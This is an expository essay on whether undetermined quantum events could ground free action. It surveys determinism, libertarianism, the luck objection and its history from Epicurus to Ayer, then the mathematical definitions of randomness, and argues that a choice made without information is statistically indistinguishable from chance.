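# Quantum chance and free agency: could undetermined physics ground free action, and why would a choice made without information look random?

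## The question and the terms it needs

Free will is the power to control one's own choices and actions, so that they are "up to" the person. Philosophers disagree about whether this power needs an open future, in which the past and the laws of nature sometimes leave more than one continuation possible. Those who think it does often look to quantum mechanics, the physics of atoms and light, which in its standard form gives only probabilities for many events. Critics commonly reply that an event governed only by probability is an accident, and that accidents don't give anyone control.

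Radioactive decay is an example of such an event. If a substance has a half-life of one minute, about half of any large batch decays within a minute, and each atom has a probability of one half of decaying in the next minute, however long it has already lasted. Under the decay law set out in the review *Quantum Random Number Generators* (2016), the probability that an atom survives for a time t is e^(−λt), where λ is a constant for the substance (here about 0.693 per minute). If the atom has already lasted for a time s, the probability that it survives for a further time t is e^(−λ(s+t)) divided by e^(−λs), which is again e^(−λt). About one atom in a thousand survives for ten minutes, and it is then no more likely to decay in the next minute than a newly formed atom. As of *Signature of nonexponential nuclear decay* (2015), precision tests on radioactive nuclei had found no departure from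 this law. Quantum mechanics predicts a departure very early in a nucleus's life, but the tests began hours after the nuclei formed, too late to detect it.

Suppose that the atom "chooses" whether to decay, and that it has no memory and no senses. Without memory, its choice cannot depend on how long it has existed. Without senses, its choice cannot depend on whether a neighbouring atom has decayed. The choice can depend only on what the atom is like at that moment, and on the standard account all undecayed atoms of that kind are alike.

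An observer would have little evidence to distinguish choice from chance. One atom yields one result, and either result fits a probability of one half. A million atoms decaying by chance would yield about 500,000 decays in the first minute, give or take a thousand. A million atoms choosing separately, each equally inclined to decay or not, would yield the same. If every atom of the kind preferred to stay whole, physicists would list the substance as stable.

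This example involves two claims. The first is that agents, meaning beings that act, need undetermined causes to act freely. The second is that nobody can tell an undetermined event from chance if the event has no access to information, either from a record of the past or from a signal in its surroundings. Making the second claim precise requires a definition of randomness. The claims are in tension but consistent. Someone could accept both and conclude that freedom requires undetermined causes together with memory and perception. The second claim also leaves open whether the atom really chooses, because it concerns only what an observer could find out.

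### Determinism and its denial

Determinism is the thesis that the complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens later. *Reframing the Free Will Debate* (Potter, Ellis and Mitchell, 2025) starts from the philosopher Peter van Inwagen's shorter version, that there is "at any instant exactly one physically possible future". In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, Ted goes to the fridge for a beer as a football game starts on television. If determinism is true, the state of the world in 1900 and the laws already entail that trip. Ted's thirst and the game also help cause it, and they look like good reasons for getting a beer. But the state of the world in 1900 is not one of Ted's reasons, and he had no control over it.

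The definition has to cover the whole world because a smaller region can be affected by things outside it. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, Mary stays outdoors a little longer because a bright blue star has caught her eye. A month earlier the starlight was still outside the solar system, so the state of the solar system then did not fix what she would do.

Determinism differs from fatalism, the view that certain events will occur no matter what anyone does. Under determinism, Ted's thirst helps cause him to get up, and without it he might have stayed on the sofa. Determinism also does not mean, by definition, that nobody acts freely. Open Education Alberta's *Existence of Free Will* points out that this conclusion needs a further argument.

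Indeterminism is the denial of determinism, the thesis that at some times more than one future is physically possible. Given the same state of the world in 1900 and the same laws, Ted might or might not have gone to the fridge. The thesis is weak enough to be true in a world described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, where particles spontaneously appear once every thousand years, somewhere in a region a thousand light-years in radius, and everything else is deterministic. Those particles would hardly make Ted any freer. Anyone who thinks that free action needs undetermined causes must therefore place them somewhere in the making of a decision.

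### The positions on free action

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on free will gives two common answers to what makes an act up to someone: the person could have done otherwise, or the person is the source of the act. Its entry *Compatibilism* (2004) illustrates both. A voter with two candidates in front of her seems able to choose either, and her freedom seems to lie at least partly in that ability. Someone who picks up a cup of coffee seems to produce that movement, whereas her heartbeat just happens to her. Many philosophers think freedom requires both conditions, but they dispute what each involves.

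Compatibilism is the view that people could act freely even if determinism were true. Suppose the voter thinks it over and marks her ballot as she wants to, and nobody forces her. For a compatibilist that may be enough, even if her wants have causes from before her birth. The simplest version, which defines freedom as doing what one wants with nothing in the way, is too simple because a person who is hallucinating may meet that condition, and few would call her free. Compatibilists have therefore added conditions or given other accounts of the control that free action requires.

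Incompatibilism is the view that nobody acts freely if determinism is true. An incompatibilist would say that the same voter, in a deterministic world, did not mark her ballot freely, however calm and unforced she was. The past and the laws of nature allowed only one choice, and conditions sufficient for her making it were in place before she existed. Incompatibilists need not think that anyone is free, and some hold that indeterminism would not supply freedom either.

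Libertarianism, which is unrelated to the political view of that name, adds to incompatibilism the claim that some actions are free, and therefore that determinism is false. Its two main causal versions differ over what causes a free decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* illustrates each with an example.

In event-causal libertarianism, the causes of a free action are events and states in the agent, such as noticing a reason or wanting something. For example, Elena may have fairly strong reasons to stay late at work and somewhat weaker reasons to go home. Recognising the stronger reasons causes her to decide to stay, but until she decides, there is a chance that she won't. In its simplest form, this view is a compatibilist account of action plus the requirement that the causes don't determine the result, and critics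 ask what control that requirement could add.

Agent-causal libertarianism holds that the agent causes the decision, and that this causing does not consist in events inside the agent causing it. Leo is wondering whether to tell the truth or to lie. He sees reasons for each, and each decision has some probability. Whichever he makes, he makes it only if he, Leo, causes it. Most philosophers would accept that the sun causes sunburn, but they take this as shorthand for events in the sun and in the skin. Agent-causal theorists refuse to translate Leo's causing his decision in the same way. (A smaller group of libertarians holds that free actions need no cause at all.)

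Some philosophers make agent causation less exotic by arguing that every substance, living or not, causes things in this basic sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes the awkward result that an electron, too, may then be "an undetermined determinant of what it does". Something else would have to distinguish Leo from the electron, perhaps that he acts for a purpose.

### Chance and the Born rule

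Philosophers of science use "chance" to mean the objective probability of an outcome, given the laws of nature and the present state. A coin about to be tossed has a certain chance of landing heads whatever anyone believes about it, and it would have that chance even if nobody ever tossed another coin. Chance belongs to the process, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness* explains. A coin that someone places heads up on a table does not show heads by chance, even though it shows the same face as a coin that was tossed and landed heads.

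Coins may be a poor example, though, because studies have shown that tosses with precisely controlled starting conditions give identical results. Quantum mechanics has better candidates, and the Born rule gives their probabilities.

A half-silvered mirror lets half of a light beam through and reflects the other half. A photon, the smallest unit of light, does not divide, so either a detector behind the mirror registers it or a detector to the side does. Quantum mechanics describes the photon before detection by a wave function, which assigns a number called an amplitude to each possible result. Under the Born rule, the probability of a result is the square of the size of its amplitude. At the half-silvered mirror, each amplitude has size 1/√2, about 0.707, so each result has a probability of one half. A mirror with amplitudes of 0.6 and 0.8 would give probabilities of 36% and 64%.

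The rule makes some outcomes certain. A polarising beam splitter, used in place of the mirror, sorts light by the direction in which it vibrates. A photon polarised at 45 degrees is equally likely to leave by the vertical or the horizontal output. At 30 degrees from the vertical, the probability of the vertical output is 75%. A vertically polarised photon always leaves by the vertical output. Galvão, de Lima and colleagues (2026) stress in *Quantum Random Number Generators* that quantum theory allows such deterministic cases, and that the outcome depends on the state of the system as well as on the measurement.

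Engineers use half-silvered mirrors to make random numbers, writing 0 when one detector fires and 1 when the other does. They sometimes describe photons in the language of agency, without meaning that a photon deliberates. *A Fast and Compact Quantum Random Number Generator* describes the individual "decisions" of photons as random and independent of each other, and puts "decisions" in quotation marks. *Optical Quantum Random Number Generator* refers to the "choice of single photons" with no quotation marks around "choice".

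The optical device also shows how an apparatus's memory of its last result can affect such a record. At a million pulses a second or more, a version with two detectors would follow a 0 with a 1 more often than with another 0, because a detector that has just fired needs time to recover.

### Unpredictable and undetermined

An event is unpredictable for someone who cannot work out beforehand whether it will happen. It is undetermined if the past and the laws of nature do not fix whether it will happen. Only unpredictability depends on who is predicting and what they know. Eagle (2005), in *Randomness is Unpredictability*, defines randomness by what a predictor can know, which would allow a deterministic process to be random.

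Most of the "random" numbers used in computing come from pseudo-random generators, which are programs and circuits whose output is unpredictable in this sense but still determined. Galvão and colleagues work through a tiny one that holds three binary digits. At each step it compares the first digit with the last, writes a 1 at the front if they differ and a 0 if they match, and drops the last digit. Starting from 101, it passes through 010, 001, 100, 110, 111 and 011, then returns to 101 on the seventh step. The dropped digits are 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, and then the sequence repeats. Someone who saw only the first few would struggle to guess the next, but someone who also knew the rule could work out all the rest from three. Practical generators have far longer cycles and pass demanding statistical tests, but their starting digits still determine everything they produce.

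Ordinary mechanics can also produce sequences that look random. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an ideal billiard table with a rounded obstacle, where the ball obeys deterministic laws but every bounce magnifies tiny differences in its direction. Someone who notes every 30 seconds which quarter of the table the ball is in will get a highly random sequence, but noting its position ten times a second on a grid of two-centimetre squares will give one that is far from random.

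An undetermined process can also be predictable in aggregate. On the standard account, nothing determines which atoms in a lump of radium will decay this year, and nobody can say which ones will, yet physicists can accurately predict what fraction will decay.

The memoryless pattern of decay does not show that decay is undetermined. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *What Can Actually Be Proved About the Einstein-Podolsky-Rosen Paradox?*, give a counterexample. Suppose that every atom has a fixed lifetime from the moment it forms, and that the lifetimes across many atoms follow the exponential law. An observer who cannot tell how long each atom will last would find the same pattern that physicists find now, including survivors that seem no closer to decaying than new atoms. Sienicki and Sienicki do not propose this as a theory of decay. The record of decays fits chance events, hidden fixed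 lifetimes and uninformed choices equally well.

The Born rule alone does not show that measurement results are undetermined. In Bohmian mechanics, a deterministic version of quantum theory, particles always have definite positions. Their starting positions and the wave function determine each result, and the Born probabilities reflect ignorance of those positions.

### The dilemma

With these terms the difficulty for free action takes four lines:

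1. Either the past and the laws fix what an agent does, or they do not.
2. If they fix it, the act seems not to be up to the agent.
3. If they do not fix it, the act seems to be chance, and so again not up to the agent.
4. So, either way, the act seems not to be up to the agent.

Compatibilists reject the second line. They say an act can still be the agent's own if the past shapes it through her own wants and judgement. Incompatibilists answer with the consequence argument, according to which nobody controls the remote past or the laws, and therefore nobody controls what follows from them. Libertarians reject the third line and face the luck objection that if nothing settled which way a choice went, the outcome was luck.

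The third line also moves quickly from "undetermined" to "chance". Indeterminism requires only that more than one future be possible, not that the laws give each future a probability, so an undetermined act could in principle have no probability. An act that does have a probability may still be more than a matter of chance. Even if there was a 70% probability that Leo would tell the truth, the agent-causal theorist will insist that Leo still did it. It is fair to ask whether that explains the act or only labels it, but the probability alone does not settle the question.

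Potter and colleagues argue that physics is not deterministic. They think it seems hard to ground free action in undetermined physics partly because philosophers often imagine a determined chain of events with an occasional random break, like the click of a Geiger counter in the brain. If the result depends on a microscopic accident inside the agent, it is hard to see how she controls anything. Potter and colleagues propose instead that physical states are indefinite everywhere, and that the question to ask is where control comes from.

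The two halves of the dilemma need separate tests. Proving that determined acts can be free would not show that undetermined events, such as an atom's decay, can ground free action. Nor would a convincing account of how agents control undetermined acts show that free acts must be undetermined.

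## Chance as a source of freedom, from Epicurus to the 1950s

### The swerving atom

Epicurus, who taught in Athens around 300 BC, adopted an older theory in which everything, minds included, consists of atoms moving in empty space. Democritus, who developed the theory, held that all atomic motion happens by necessity. But according to later authors, Epicurus held that an atom occasionally swerves sideways by the smallest possible distance, at no fixed time or place.

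The fullest account is a Latin poem of the first century BC. Lucretius, in *De Rerum Natura*, gave the swerve two jobs. Atoms fall through the void at equal speeds whatever their weight, so without a swerve they would fall like raindrops, never collide and never form anything. The second job concerns the will:

1. If every motion arises from earlier motions in a fixed order, no creature has a will free from fate.
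2. Creatures evidently do have such a will.
3. Nothing comes from nothing, so this power must have a basis in the atoms.
4. Weight and collisions cannot supply it, so atoms must also swerve.

Lucretius used racehorses to support the second step. When the starting gates open, the horses take a moment to surge forward because, he argued, the mind's impulse has to spread through the body. But a man who is shoved moves at once, against his will, until he stops himself.

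Even if all four steps hold, they don't explain how a random sideways movement helps anyone choose. Epicurus seems to have seen the difficulty. In a letter quoted in Information Philosopher's *Marcus Tullius Cicero*, he distinguished what happens by necessity, by chance and through our own agency, and attached praise and blame only to the last. Scholars disagree about the swerve's role in choice. Keršys (2022), in *Epicurus' Swerve and the Randomness Objection to Free Will*, surveys several who think a swerve in the mind starts each voluntary act. Keršys prefers to see the swerve as a background condition that keeps more than one course open while the mind deliberates and chooses. But Epicurus thought the mind was made of atoms too, so its choice must itself be either determined or random unless the mind has powers that nobody could deduce from its atoms, as Keršys thinks it does. Bobzien,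 in *Did Epicurus Discover the Free-Will Problem?*, finds no evidence that Epicurus thought the swerve played any part in decisions. On Bobzien's reading, a person's mental disposition fully determines each act, and the swerve only ensures that adults' dispositions were not necessary from the start.

Ancient critics attacked the swerve itself. In *On Fate*, Cicero asked what causes it, and whether the atoms cast lots to decide which will swerve. He added that if atoms swerve by nature, their swerving is as necessary as their falling.

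Cicero preferred the answer of Carneades, a Greek philosopher of the second century BC, who thought the Epicureans could have defended voluntary motion without any swerve. People call a jar empty when it has no wine, without meaning that it contains a perfect vacuum. Similarly, when they say that someone wants something "without cause", they mean without an earlier cause outside the person. An atom falling through the void needs no outside push, because falling is its nature. Likewise, a voluntary movement of the mind is caused by its own nature, which is to be in our power.

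Information Philosopher, a website by Bob Doyle, calls Carneades probably the first explicit agent-causal libertarian. The comparison between mind and atom is loose, though, because weight always moves an atom the same way, while a mind sometimes chooses to sit and sometimes to walk, and "its own nature" does not explain why it chose one at that moment. The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus also appealed to inner nature, but in defence of fate. He argued that someone who pushes a roller starts it moving, but it rolls because of its own shape. Similarly, a sight or sound prompts a person to assent, but the assent still comes from the person, and if that is enough for freedom, undetermined atoms are unnecessary.

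### Laplace's intelligence and Maxwell's watershed

Pierre-Simon Laplace, a French mathematician, gave determinism its standard image in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814). He imagined an intelligence that knows every force in nature and the position of every body at one instant, and that can do the calculations. It would know the future and the past with certainty. Laplace based this on the principle that nothing happens without a sufficient cause, and he applied the principle to the will. If a will acted in one of two exactly similar situations and not in the other, its choice would be an effect without a cause, which Laplace, citing Leibniz, called the blind chance of the Epicureans. *Continuity, Causality and Determinism in Mathematical Physics* (van Strien, 2014) traces Laplace's determinism to such general principles and not to any theorem of mechanics. Whether the equations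 of mechanics always allow only one future therefore remained an open question.

The Scottish physicist James Clerk Maxwell discussed free will in an 1873 talk at Cambridge, *Essay on Determinism and Free Will*. He called a system unstable when an infinitely small change in its present state can make a finite difference later. Examples are a rock balanced on a mountainside and a forest that one spark could set alight. Maxwell thought that living things have many such "singular points", and human beings the most. At these points an influence too small to measure may decide what follows, much as a tiny deviation at a watershed decides which valley a traveller descends into. According to the doctrine of free will, that influence is sometimes the self.

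Maxwell thought the will had little scope to act. He compared it to Lucretius's swerving atoms, and noted that singular points are isolated, so one can often predict what crowds or people of settled character will do. He did not claim to have proved that the will is free, but he hoped that the study of instability would weaken a prejudice in favour of determinism.

The weak point in the argument is the tiny influence. However small it is, Laplace's intelligence can include it in the calculation if earlier events fix its size. An unstable system can be fully determined, like the billiard table with the rounded obstacle.

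The French mathematician Joseph Boussinesq tried to do without even a tiny influence. In a memoir of 1877, which *The Boussinesq Debate* (2015) describes, he showed that some differential equations, the kind that physicists use to describe motion, have more than one solution from the same starting point. The philosopher John Norton later devised a simple case. A ball sits on top of a dome, shaped so that the ball's outward acceleration equals the square root of its distance r from the top:

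r″ = √r

A ball that stays at the top forever satisfies this equation. So does a ball that stays there until some time T and then slides off with r = (t − T)⁴/144, because its acceleration is then (t − T)²/12, which equals √r. The equation does not determine T or the direction of the slide.

Boussinesq proposed that in living bodies a "directing principle" settles such cases without exerting any force. Physiologists at the time were using the conservation of energy to argue that minds cannot move matter, and van Strien reads both Boussinesq and Maxwell as replying to them. Maxwell admired the idea and told the scientist Francis Galton in a letter that Boussinesq "does the whole business". Other readers doubted that the extra solutions were physically realistic. A real dome consists of molecules and never has exactly the required shape.

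Boussinesq's proposal differs from the later quantum ones because his equations leave the outcome open without giving it any probability. A mind that settled the outcome would therefore have no statistical law to break.

### James: chance offers and the agent selects

William James, the American psychologist and philosopher, defended chance by arguing that the word implies very little about an event. In *The Dilemma of Determinism* (1884), a lecture to divinity students at Harvard, he accused "soft determinists", who would now be called compatibilists, of burying the factual question of whether more than one future is really possible in a "quagmire of evasion". James complained that his friends rejected this possibility because it implied chance, which they equated with madness. He replied that "chance" is a purely negative word. It means only that the rest of the world did not guarantee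 an event, and leaves open what the event is like. A gift is a matter of chance in this sense, because the recipient had no claim to it.

William James's example was his walk home after the lecture, along either Divinity Avenue or Oxford Street. Suppose he takes Divinity Avenue, and some power then winds the world back ten minutes and lets it run again. Everything is as before, except that this time he takes Oxford Street. Determinists must hold that one of these walks was impossible all along, but an onlooker who saw both could not tell which one. Either street is a sensible way for James to get home, so an undetermined choice need not look irrational.

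James's onlooker also cannot find anything that made the difference between the two walks, and later critics of libertarianism pressed this point by imagining time rewound in the same way. James rejected determinism for moral reasons and had not offered the example as proof that it is false. People regret a murder and think it ought not to have happened, and James could not accept a world in which something else ought to have happened but never could have.

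James's earlier essay, *Great Men and Their Environment*, gives chance a role before the choice. In it, new ideas first appear as accidental products of an unstable brain, and the surroundings then confirm or reject them, as natural selection keeps or discards variations in animals. James reprinted the essay with the lecture in *The Will to Believe*. In the resulting picture, chance supplies the alternatives and the agent selects among them. Bromhall describes this as a universe "built on chance, choice, and a local teleology", where the teleology is the purposes of particular agents.

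### Peirce: habit between chance and mind

Charles Sanders Peirce, an American logician and a friend of James, went further and made chance the starting point of everything. He set out the view, which he called tychism after the Greek word for chance, in five articles in the journal *The Monist* between 1891 and 1893. He told the editor, Paul Carus, that the second of them contained the strongest argument he had ever made, according to a letter shown in SCRC Exhibits' *The Doctrine of Necessity Examined*. The argument runs roughly as follows:

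1. No measurement shows that a law of nature holds exactly. Every measurement has some error, which could hide small departures.
2. Regularity needs explaining. Nobody asks why a coin sometimes lands heads and sometimes tails, but a coin that always lands heads calls for an explanation.
3. The laws of nature are regularities, and explaining them by further laws only postpones the question.
4. So they must have grown out of something irregular, as habits do, and some irregularity remains.

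Carus, a convinced determinist, published two replies within months, and the exchange continued into the following year, according to SCRC Exhibits' *An Open Debate on Indeterminism/Determinism*. The fourth step is the easiest to doubt, because a tendency to form habits looks like another law that needs explaining. Peirce answered that the tendency first arose by chance and then strengthened itself, since it is also a habit. His answer is ingenious, but it assumes that the first chance event could have a lasting effect.

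In the fourth article, *Man's Glassy Essence* (1892), Peirce connected chance with mind. He held that what looks like chance from outside is feeling from inside, and that matter is mind whose habits have become so fixed that it appears to follow exact laws. A habit makes an action more likely because it has been done before, so the action's probability depends on a record of the past. This counts against treating every chance event as a small free choice.

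A simple model, which mathematicians studied in the 1920s, shows what this adds to chance. An urn holds one black ball and one white ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. The probability that the first draw is white is one half. If the first nine draws are all white, ten of the eleven balls are then white, so the probability that the next draw is white is 10/11. The probability that the first ten draws are all white is one in 11, compared with one in 1,024 for ten heads from a fair coin.

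Each draw is still a matter of chance, but two urns that start out alike can develop different, fairly stable tendencies because of their histories. A radioactive atom cannot develop such a tendency because it retains no trace of its past. In Peirce's terms, an isolated chance event might involve a brief feeling, but it would have no character to express. Character requires the results of earlier chance events to influence later ones.

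### Quantum events and the smoker's dilemma

In the 1920s, physics made chance part of its laws. In *The Nature of the Physical World* (1928), the British astronomer Arthur Eddington wrote that science "withdraws its moral opposition to freewill" (quoted by Information Philosopher). But a single quantum event is far too small to lift an arm, so the idea that quantum chance makes free action possible needed some way to magnify such events.

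Arthur Compton, an American physicist, showed in 1931 that magnification is possible in principle. A photon might go either of two ways, and a detector and amplifier could make its path decide whether a stick of dynamite explodes. In 1932 Pascual Jordan suggested that living things contain amplifiers of this kind, with a few molecules steering the whole organism. Jordan was no outsider to the subject. *Quantum Mechanics in Context* credits him, more than anyone else, with an elegant formulation of matrix mechanics, the first version of modern quantum theory. Esfeld (2000), in *Is quantum indeterminism relevant to free will*, traces a line from Jordan to philosophers of the 1980s. What they share comes to this:

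1. Physical laws do not fix when or how certain quantum events happen.
2. The nervous system amplifies some of these events into actions.
3. The mind settles how those events go.
4. Since no law had fixed them, the mind breaks no law.

Erwin Schrödinger, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, attacked the last two steps in *Indeterminism and Free Will* (1936), using the example of deciding whether to smoke a cigarette before breakfast. If the decision is a quantum event, the theory gives each outcome a definite probability, say 30% for smoking and 70% for not smoking. If he can change those odds by being firm, he can override the laws of nature. If he cannot, it is hard to see why he should feel responsible for how often he smokes.

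If the odds hold every morning, as in the first alternative, the probability of 30 mornings in a row without a cigarette is 0.7 to the power of 30, or about one in 44,000. Yet people do give up smoking. This is the statistics objection, that a will which settled undetermined events would break the statistical laws that govern them. Eddington had already seen the problem, and in 1928 he supposed that the mind must be able to alter the odds. He later gave up that idea, finding no "halfway-house" between chance and determinism.

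Schrödinger returned to the point in a 1949 BBC talk, saying that free use of the choice "would infringe the statistical laws". kloimhardt (2025), who published a transcript, replies that drivers freely keep to speed limits and still produce stable averages. This shows that free acts can be regular, but not why they should match odds that physics had fixed in advance, regardless of anyone's reasons. Elizabeth Anscombe later argued that a statistical law can hold while leaving the pattern of individual events open. Schrödinger also assumes that the odds stay at 30:70 while the smoker's resolve grows. If resolve alters the state of his brain, the laws may give new odds, and he can stand firm without breaking them. But then his choice is explained mostly by his resolve and little by the quantum event.

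Schrödinger thought that the open alternatives were an illusion. His example was a guest at a boring formal dinner who feels like jumping on the table and trampling the dishes, and may even think he could, but can't. Schrödinger also thought that the parts of an organism that matter for its behaviour are probably too large to be affected by quantum uncertainty, a question on which there is now much more evidence. He ended his note by praising the chemist F. G. Donnan's idea that an organism is a "historical" system, whose reactions depend on its past as well as on its present state and surroundings.

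### Hobart and Ayer: an undetermined act belongs to nobody

Schrödinger's objection would disappear if the undetermined events followed no statistical law. Two philosophers gave arguments that would still apply. Hobart (1934), in *Free Will as Involving Determination and Inconceivable Without It*, a paper that Dickinson Miller published under a pseudonym, started from praise and blame:

1. To blame someone for an act is to judge the character that produced it ("How selfish of me!").
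2. An act tells us about someone's character only so far as it comes from that character.
3. So far as an act comes from someone's character, that character determines it.
4. So far as an act is undetermined, then, nobody deserves praise or blame for it.

Hobart argued that an undetermined volition might as well have been put into a person's mind by a "freakish demon". It would be as if his legs suddenly carried him somewhere he did not prefer to go. Hobart did not claim that determinism is true, and he allowed that the world may contain some "slight undetermined swervings", but he argued that they would make people less free, in exact proportion to their size.

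Eddington had wondered why anyone should struggle to give up smoking if physical laws already determine that he will smoke tomorrow. Hobart replied that this confuses determinism with fatalism, since the struggle is itself one of the causes of what happens. He added that the smoker could have done otherwise, in the sense that he would have if he had preferred to. Incompatibilists find this sense too weak, since under determinism the past and the laws also fixed what he preferred.

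Libertarians mainly dispute the third step. "Comes from" means something like "is caused by", and a cause need not make its effect certain. Elena's reasons for staying late caused her decision without guaranteeing it. Her decision still expresses her character, unlike a demon's whim. Hobart could still ask what made the difference between staying and going, but that objection is narrower than the charge that her decision came from nowhere.

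The British philosopher A. J. Ayer put the dilemma more bluntly in *Freedom and Necessity* (*Philosophical Essays*, 1954; reprinted in Watson, *Free Will*, 1982). If a man's choice is an accident, it would be irrational to hold him responsible for it. If it isn't an accident, then presumably it has a causal explanation, and "we are led back to determinism". Appealing to his character only moves the question back, because he acquired that character either by accident or not.

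Ayer's own solution was to contrast freedom with constraint instead of with causation. In his view, a man with a pistol at his head is not free, and neither is a kleptomaniac, who would steal even if he decided not to. An ordinary thief could carry out a decision not to steal, so he acts freely even though his decision to steal has causes.

Even if a choice is not an accident, it does not follow that it was determined. Earlier in the same essay, Ayer observed that scientists sometimes have to be content with statistical laws. If such laws can explain events, a choice may have an explanation without having been determined.

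### Moving the chance to before the choice

James's division of labour suggests another answer to Hobart, who objected to chance in the volition itself. If the chance comes earlier, while ideas are occurring to the agent, the volition can still come from her character. The philosopher Karl Popper moved towards this view in a 1965 lecture in Compton's memory. He thought that a quantum switch in the brain could at best model snap decisions, and he proposed trial and error as something between pure chance and rigid determinism. He later compared free choice to natural selection, which works on variations that arise by chance.

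Daniel Dennett gave the idea a precise form in *On Giving Libertarians What They Say They Want* (1978), although he was a compatibilist. In his model, a process in a person facing a decision produces considerations, and its output is partly undetermined. She rejects some considerations as irrelevant. The rest enter her reasoning, which leads to the decision and may itself be fully determined. Her reasons then make her act intelligible, yet nobody could have deduced it from the past. Doyle has since defended a similar two-stage model, which he credits to James.

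Suppose Anna is offered a job abroad. There is a one-half chance that, before she answers, it will occur to her that her father is getting frail. If it does, she will certainly turn the job down, and if it doesn't, she will certainly accept. Either decision would be reasonable and recognisably hers, but which one she makes depends on whether the thought comes to her, and she has no say in that. A libertarian who wants the decision itself to be open will say that the chance comes too early, because only one decision is possible once the thought has or hasn't occurred. Hobart could ask what Anna gains from having any chance involved. Doyle can answer that she may put off deciding and wait for more ideas, but whether she does will also depend on her character and on what occurs to her.

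## How randomness was defined, and why an uninformed choice looks like it

Hobart and Ayer argued that an undetermined act would be an accident, but neither needed an exact definition of randomness, which mathematicians found hard to give. People suspect a trick if a coin lands heads twenty times in a row. Yet with a fair coin, the probability of that sequence is one in 1,048,576, the same as for any other particular sequence of twenty tosses, however irregular. Bienvenu, Shafer and Shen, in *On the history of martingales in the study of randomness*, trace such puzzles to the eighteenth century, when Laplace and others debated whether letters on a table that spell CONSTANTINOPOLITANENSIBUS could have landed that way by chance.

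### Betting systems

In 1919 Richard von Mises, an applied mathematician and philosopher, proposed to define a random sequence as one that no gambling system can exploit. His definition covers infinite sequences. The share of each result must settle towards a limit, such as one half for heads in fair coin tosses, and must settle towards the same limit in any subsequence that a gambler picks out by a rule. The rule may use the position of a toss and the results of earlier tosses, but not the result of the toss itself. "Bet after every head" and "bet on every toss whose number is prime" are allowed.

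The sequence 101010… meets the first condition, because half its digits are 1s. But it fails the second, because a gambler who bets on 1 at every odd-numbered toss wins every time.

Weaker versions of the second condition allow sequences that are easy to predict. Popper and others proposed, in effect, to allow only rules that select tosses coming right after a given pattern. Such rules give no advantage on the sequence 011011100…, made by running together the binary numbers 0, 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on, because in the long run every pattern of a given length appears equally often. But anyone who knows how the sequence is built can predict every digit, and von Mises would not call a predictable sequence random.

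Allowing every rule causes the opposite problem. For any sequence of 0s and 1s, some mathematical function gives a rule that selects exactly the 1s. The American logician Alonzo Church pointed out in 1940 that no sequence would then be random, unless the probability of a 1 was 0 or 1. He proposed allowing only rules that an algorithm can apply, since a roulette player cannot use a rule without a way to compute it. Almost all sequences of fair coin tosses satisfy this version of the definition.

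Whether a sequence is random in this sense therefore depends on what information the bettor may use. A roulette player who knows only the past spins cannot expect to gain. If an accomplice controls the wheel with a magnet and signals each number in advance, the player can win every time on the same spins. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, von Mises thought the context should settle which rules count. His own rules used only earlier results, but the idea extends easily to outside signals. We can then ask whether any available information helps to predict the next result.

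### Short descriptions and statistical tests

In the 1960s Andrei Kolmogorov, in Moscow, and Gregory Chaitin, then a student in New York, independently arrived at a definition that also works for finite sequences. A sequence is random, roughly, if no program that prints it is much shorter than the sequence itself. A short program can print a million 0s, but a program that prints the results of a million coin tosses will usually have to contain those results.

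Most sequences are random in this sense, because there are too few short programs to produce them all. There are 2ⁿ sequences of n binary digits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻⁹ programs that are at least ten digits shorter. So fewer than one sequence in 512 can be shortened by ten digits or more.

The length of the shortest program depends partly on the programming language, but the difference hardly matters for long sequences. A more serious problem is that no algorithm can find the shortest program for every sequence. A long output from a good pseudo-random generator may look impossible to shorten, even though the generator and its starting digits together form a short program that produces it.

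The Swedish mathematician Per Martin-Löf, who had studied with Kolmogorov, defined an infinite sequence as random if it passes every statistical test that an algorithm could carry out. Each test checks for a peculiarity that a fair coin has zero probability of producing, such as a 1 in every seventh place forever. This definition excludes sequences of a kind that the French mathematician Jean Ville had found in the 1930s. Those sequences meet von Mises's conditions, even with Church's restriction, but their share of 1s approaches one half only from above, whereas with a fair coin the share should keep crossing one half.

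Ville had suggested replacing von Mises's rules with betting strategies that also vary the size of the bet. By the 1970s Claus-Peter Schnorr and others had shown that, under suitable technical conditions, the definitions based on tests, compression and betting agree. An infinite sequence passes all of Martin-Löf's tests exactly when no program can shorten its opening stretches by much, and exactly when no betting strategy makes unlimited gains on it. This covers every strategy for which an algorithm can produce estimates that rise towards the gambler's capital. Schnorr proved that strategies whose capital an algorithm can compute to any precision are not enough, because some sequences defeat all of them and still fail one of Martin-Löf's tests.

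The second approach can also take account of what someone already knows. Martin-Löf's *The Definition of Random Sequences* (1966) starts from Kolmogorov's measure of the complexity of one object when another is given. A computer may need a long program to produce an irregular sequence from nothing, but only a very short one if it already has a copy.

### The uninformed chooser

An uninformed chooser is a supposed chooser whose outcome cannot depend on any record of the past or signal from its surroundings. The atom with no memory and no senses was an example. Suppose that such a chooser picks 1 or 0 on each trial. Call the outcome X, and let H stand for all the records and signals available beforehand, including the earlier outcomes and anything stored inside the chooser. If X cannot depend on H, then learning H should leave the probabilities of X unchanged:

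P(X = 1 given H) = p, whatever H is

This is statistical independence. Suppose that p is 0.7 and the chooser picks 1, 1, 0, 1. The probability of the first 1 is 0.7. The probability of the second is also 0.7, because the first makes no difference to it. The probability of the 0 is 0.3, and that of the last 1 is 0.7. Multiplying these gives 0.1029. In general, the probability of a particular sequence of n choices with k 1s is

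pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

A coin with a 70% chance of landing on the side marked 1 also has a probability of 0.1029 of producing the sequence 1, 1, 0, 1. The formula for the coin is the same for every sequence.

Statisticians compare two hypotheses by dividing the probability of the data under one by their probability under the other. This number, the likelihood ratio, is the factor by which the data should change the odds between the hypotheses. For "chooser" against "chance", the ratio is always 1. Someone who initially gives a 1% probability that the device is choosing should still give 1% after a billion trials.

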